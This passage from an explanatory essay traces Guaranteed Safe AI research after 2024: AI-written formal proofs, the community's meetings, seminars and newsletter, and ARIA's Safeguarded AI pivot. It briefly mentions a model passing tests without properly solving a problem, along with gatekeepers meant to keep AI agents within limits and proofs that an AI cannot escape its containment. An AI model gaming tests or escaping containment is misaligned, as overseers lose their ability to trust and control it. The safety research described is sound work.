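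They did, at least for proofs. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand competitive-programming problems, and the best model could prove only 13.8% of the solutions correct. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all of them (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the 1,325 proofs in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier models had a single attempt and Claude could revise its proofs up to 40 times. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude the benchmark's original task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten.

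Larger systems are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify 43 whole software repositories. The best agent, using the older model GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. The remaining proofs tended to depend on facts about the whole system that the agent hadn't found. This matters for GS AI because a plan that meets 87% of its safety rules may still break the others.

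AI has also helped verify software that people actually use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Jason Gross, one of the project's authors, was working at FAR Labs when Goldhaber described his research on the podcast in 2024. This is the oil spot's first stage much as Goldhaber imagined it, although a large AI company did the work with the verification company Theorem. Improvements in AI also seem to have been a more important cause than the GS AI framework.

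Progress on specifications has been less clear. Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications that experts had already reviewed, and don't yet know how well their results carry over to specifications written from scratch. On *VeriContest*, the best model in May wrote an acceptable specification for 57% of the problems. The audit in *Vero* lets an agent prove that a set of specifications can't be satisfied, and it exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such an audit would be useful for the proposed specification library, but it can't detect omitted rules.

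A high success rate can also hide a weak specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for writing Dafny programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of them on one set of problems. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification, and almost 95% had no guarantee about their output. The method did not require such guarantees, so the mistake is mainly in treating "verified" as "correct". In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Even in their own stricter system, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

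*LARK* (2026), a system for checking code that runs on graphics chips, avoids one form of this problem by fixing the theorem before the AI writes any proof. A mistaken agent can fail to prove the theorem but can't replace it with an easier one. Somebody still has to choose the right theorem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, say that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Dickson made much the same objection to GS AI before most of this progress.

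Proofs about the physical world are further behind. Among recent results, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) comes closest. In that work, researchers and AI agents verified a small operating system down to the instructions the processor runs. The system has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines. A computer checks the proofs, so the researchers didn't have to read them, but they were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the layers of the model, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

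A model of a processor's instructions describes what the chip is supposed to do, but a real chip can behave differently. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that the electrical disturbance changes data in neighbouring rows. He thought a full defence would need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetism and materials. A proof that a lock can't be picked would similarly have to cover springs, worn parts and small manufacturing errors, any of which might give a skilled picker something to feel.

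## Meetings, seminars and public funding after the paper

In March 2025, shortly before he wrote that nobody had started work on a suitable lock, Goldhaber helped run the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco with Ammann and Evan Miyazono. Miyazono founded Atlas Computing, a non-profit that builds prototype AI tools for writing formal specifications. After a talk by Miyazono in July 2024, Quinn Dougherty, who had just started a newsletter about the field, wrote that the position papers were "fine" but needed a roadmap, ideally one that estimated how many people each task would take. By the time of the summit, Miyazono was already trying to fill that gap.

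The summit's organizers wanted to find out what was holding the field back. Researchers, funders and people from industry met on 8 and 9 March for talks, breakout discussions and unscheduled time to plan projects together. The Beneficial AI Foundation sponsored the event, and FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that develops AI for scientific research, hosted it. The summit's website gives no attendance figure and lists no results, so it's hard to tell how much the event achieved.

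Seven of the nine speakers had signed the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which had appeared ten months earlier. They were Dalrymple, Clark Barrett of Stanford, and every core author except Szegedy. The other two were the computer scientists Luke Ong and Dawn Song. By July 2024, Dougherty reported, Song was a research lead at the Quantitative Safety AI Initiative, where all the other research leads had signed the paper. Ong was the only speaker without an obvious earlier tie to the group.

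Enough participants wanted another meeting that the organizers considered holding one in autumn 2025. It probably never took place, since the website still described it in May 2026 as something they were "looking into", and there is no sign of a date, venue or speaker list.

### The seminars and the mailing list

Other people ran the community's regular activities. Orpheus Lummis, the founder of a small Canadian non-profit now called Horizon Omega, started a monthly online series in April 2024 as the Provable AI Safety Seminars. A few months later the series took its present name, the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, from the position paper's term. According to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024), the term better suited the broad field that Lummis wanted to cover.

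The figures below come from Lummis's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review* (2024) and Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*, except the averages, which are calculated from those figures.

| | 2024 (from April) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | 8 | 6 |
| Registrations | about 490 | 249 |
| Registrations per talk | about 61 | about 42 |
| Subscribers at the end of the year | about 230 | 289 |

More people subscribed in 2025, but there were fewer talks and each attracted about a third fewer registrations. Far fewer people attended than registered. Lummis's funding appeal on Manifund, *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, puts the live audience at 15 to 25, with another 80 to 200 views of each recording within 90 days. The event page for Omohundro's May 2024 talk (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *Provable AI Safety*, 2024) lists 68 attendees, but this is so close to the average number of registrations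 that it is probably a count of registrations. The 2024 recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours of watch time, or roughly five minutes per view.

These numbers are small, but a specialist seminar can be useful with twenty people if they are the right ones. The seminars drew on a wider group than the summit did. The position paper's authors gave only four of the 14 talks in the first two years. Other speakers included Justice Sefas, on building gatekeepers for AI systems that learn by trial and error, and a pseudonymous independent researcher called GasStationManager, on coding assistants that don't make things up. Goldhaber isn't among the speakers, and Lummis's reviews don't mention him as an organizer.

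The series depended heavily on Lummis, whose accident in 2024 stopped it for two months. Volunteers kept it going in 2025. Lummis had planned an online bibliography and a debate between critics and supporters for that year, and both appeared again among the goals for 2026. Horizon Omega then secured funding for another year of seminars. They were still running in May 2026, when Lummis invited people to a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on formal guarantees for large AI models (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar May 2026*).

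The summit's website also directs readers to a public mailing list, which had 219 conversations by September 2025. Lummis, Dougherty and Miyazono had started 20 of the 30 most recently active ones. Only six of the 30 showed a reply from someone other than the person who started the conversation. Members used the list mostly to announce seminars, papers and events, although they may have continued some discussions in private. Goldhaber isn't among the participants shown for those 30 conversations, and the list's public page doesn't identify its owner.

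Still, the noticeboard was sometimes useful. In November 2024 Dougherty used it to offer places at a small Berkeley meeting on AI and formal verification. In January 2025 Agustín Martínez Suñé, then a researcher at Oxford, told members about SafePlanBench, a project he was raising money for, and Miyazono personally gave the first $500. Martínez Suñé also gave a seminar that month on making AI agents safer by having them plan in a formal language. He is now the science and technology lead of ARIA's Safeguarded AI.

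### The newsletter and its change of name

Dougherty launched the newsletter, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, in July 2024 as a monthly round-up of research and community news. Goldhaber's documented part in it is small. In the first issue, Dougherty thanked Omohundro for suggesting the title and Goldhaber for reviewing the text and suggesting a baseball metaphor. The newsletter's picture showed a baseball player, and Dougherty later pointed out that the player was clearly out rather than safe.

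The same issue included a proposal for a monthly paper club. The club was meeting by October, when members read a paper on training AI models to prove that their own answers are correct. For the next meeting, Dougherty chose a paper on a logic for comparing programs that involve chance. The mailing list shows that people returned to the October paper the following February, but there are no attendance figures.

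Dougherty had been an unlikely recruit, having told people for several years that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. The main reason was that these people expected to write all of an AI's desirable properties into a specification and prove that the system had them. GS AI appealed more to Dougherty because it seemed to treat safety as a matter of degree. Safety engineers often compare this approach to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer of protection has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

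Late in 2025 Dougherty dropped the name GS AI from the newsletter, partly because the word "guarantee" suggests one perfect barrier instead of several imperfect ones. Dougherty also thought the name sounded too much like science fiction, and saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would otherwise do. The new title refers to securing AI with formal methods, for example by proving that an AI can't escape the software confining it.

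Dougherty still liked the position paper and expected to cover mostly the same research, so this was a change of emphasis. Lummis had adopted the name because it was broad, but Dougherty now thought it suggested too strong a guarantee. That is a good objection, since a newcomer who hears "guaranteed safe" will probably expect more than a guarantee that depends on a world model.

### Who paid for the work

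The first newsletter had a section called "Funding opportunities (jk)". Dougherty reported that ARIA was closed to applications and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had stopped taking applications a few weeks earlier. Some GS AI people were on the fund's panels that year. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who controlled a budget on the funding site Manifund, was pessimistic about GS AI and unlikely to support it. Other Manifund donors still had about a million dollars to give to AI projects, but Dougherty didn't know what they thought of GS AI.

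Community work received very little funding. The charitable Long-Term Future Fund gave Lummis $6,000 for six months of seminars in 2024, and according to Manifund, the series had raised nothing in the year before the new appeal. Lummis estimated that $10,000 would pay for 12 monthly seminars and that $30,000 would also cover social events, a debate, a website and a part-time second organizer.

Safeguarded AI had £59 million. Its largest planned award, £18 million for a research organization, could have funded the seminars for well over a thousand years at the 2024 rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the seminars are video calls, but it shows how unevenly the money was spread and why a change of plan at ARIA mattered so much to the field.

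### ARIA's original plan

The programme is older than the position paper. ARIA (2024) dates the first version of its plan to February of that year. It announced the funding on 11 April, eight days before the Berkeley workshop, and aimed to demonstrate the approach in one domain by the programme's end (The Next Web, *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’*, 2024). So the paper that Goldhaber helped coordinate cannot have persuaded ARIA to fund this kind of research.

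The plan was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", which would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. First, one group of teams would make the tools: a mathematical language for world models and specifications, software to store them and check proofs, and a user interface. The budget for the software and interface was £14.2 million, shared among three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A non-profit would then receive the £18 million to develop AI systems that could work with those tools. Finally, teams in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications would try the result on real problems.

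The programme also had a political purpose. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA hoped to show that AI could be economically valuable under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Customers would receive plans that had passed the check, instead of unrestricted access to a powerful general-purpose model.

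Several people from the GS AI community worked on the programme. Dalrymple directed it, Ammann helped run it from the start, and Bengio joined as its scientific director in August 2024. ARIA also funded people who had worked on the paper. Its *Funded projects* includes Alessandro Abate, one of the 17 authors, who leads an Oxford team working on formal certification of AI agents.

Goldhaber was connected to Safeguarded AI through these colleagues. He worked with Dalrymple and Ammann on the paper, and with Ammann again on the summit. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann thanks him and Miyazono for comments on drafts. But ARIA doesn't mention Goldhaber in its list of the programme's team, its account of the change of director or the 2026 version of its plan. There is no public evidence that he held a post at ARIA or received funding from it.

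### The change of direction

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025, when applications were about to close. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. When he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved.

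His forecast has held up well so far. General-purpose models wrote most of the large proof collections that appeared in 2026, so a specialized system might have been out of date before it was finished.

ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened their scope to include the verification of software and hardware. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He also planned to give the tools away so that AI companies could train their models on them. A model can sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the problem properly, but this is much harder with a proof because a proof has to cover every case.

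ARIA later changed the applications too, dropping its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This undermined the original plan more than the cancelled award did, because a gatekeeper can protect a grid from its own AI controller but can't stop an attacker who uses an equally capable AI without a gatekeeper. Hardening the grid's software helps protect it from both the controller and the attacker.

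The new focus also leaves the programme less time to reach power grids and other infrastructure, though ARIA hasn't given up on them. These were the examples Ammann and Goldhaber used to explain GS AI in 2024, and they test the world model in a way that most software doesn't.

Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes this as normal for an agency that usually appoints its programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension. By ARIA's account, Ammann had already been running the programme alongside Dalrymple.

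In May 2026 Ammann published a new version of the programme's plan, which concludes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely" and that the programme should therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The original goal resembled Goldhaber's hope that rival developers would cooperate if they could inspect each other's guarantees. Research continues on a more modest version of that goal, how one organization can trust another's proof, for example when a regulator needs to know that a certificate describes the system it is inspecting.

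Much of the technical side of GS AI also remains, including the combination of world models, specifications and checkable certificates. Ammann adds that a specification can limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a grid has a three-in-a-million chance of a blackout in the next hour if nobody intervenes, and the AI's plan would reduce it to two in a million. A fixed limit of one in a million would reject this plan, even though it makes the grid safer, while a relative limit could allow it. The disadvantage is that the world model must correctly predict what would happen both with and without the plan. If it exaggerates the danger of doing nothing, a harmful plan may look like an improvement.

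Ammann made the case for using proofs in cybersecurity in an open letter that summer, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published by SoTA Letters. AI helps attackers and defenders find software flaws about equally well, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems that they can't easily switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but the labour required has been an obstacle. The best-known verified operating-system core, seL4, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Ammann thinks AI can make this take far less labour, though she accepts that writing the right specification for a real system remains hard.

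ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes another call, open to new applicants, in which teams work in eight-week stages while a separate group tries to break what they build. This tests the proofs well, because attackers aren't limited by the assumptions in a world model.

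The programme ends in late 2027. Its tools will be free for anyone to use, but Ammann lists maintaining, documenting and governing them among the unsolved problems, along with finding a community of contributors to look after them.
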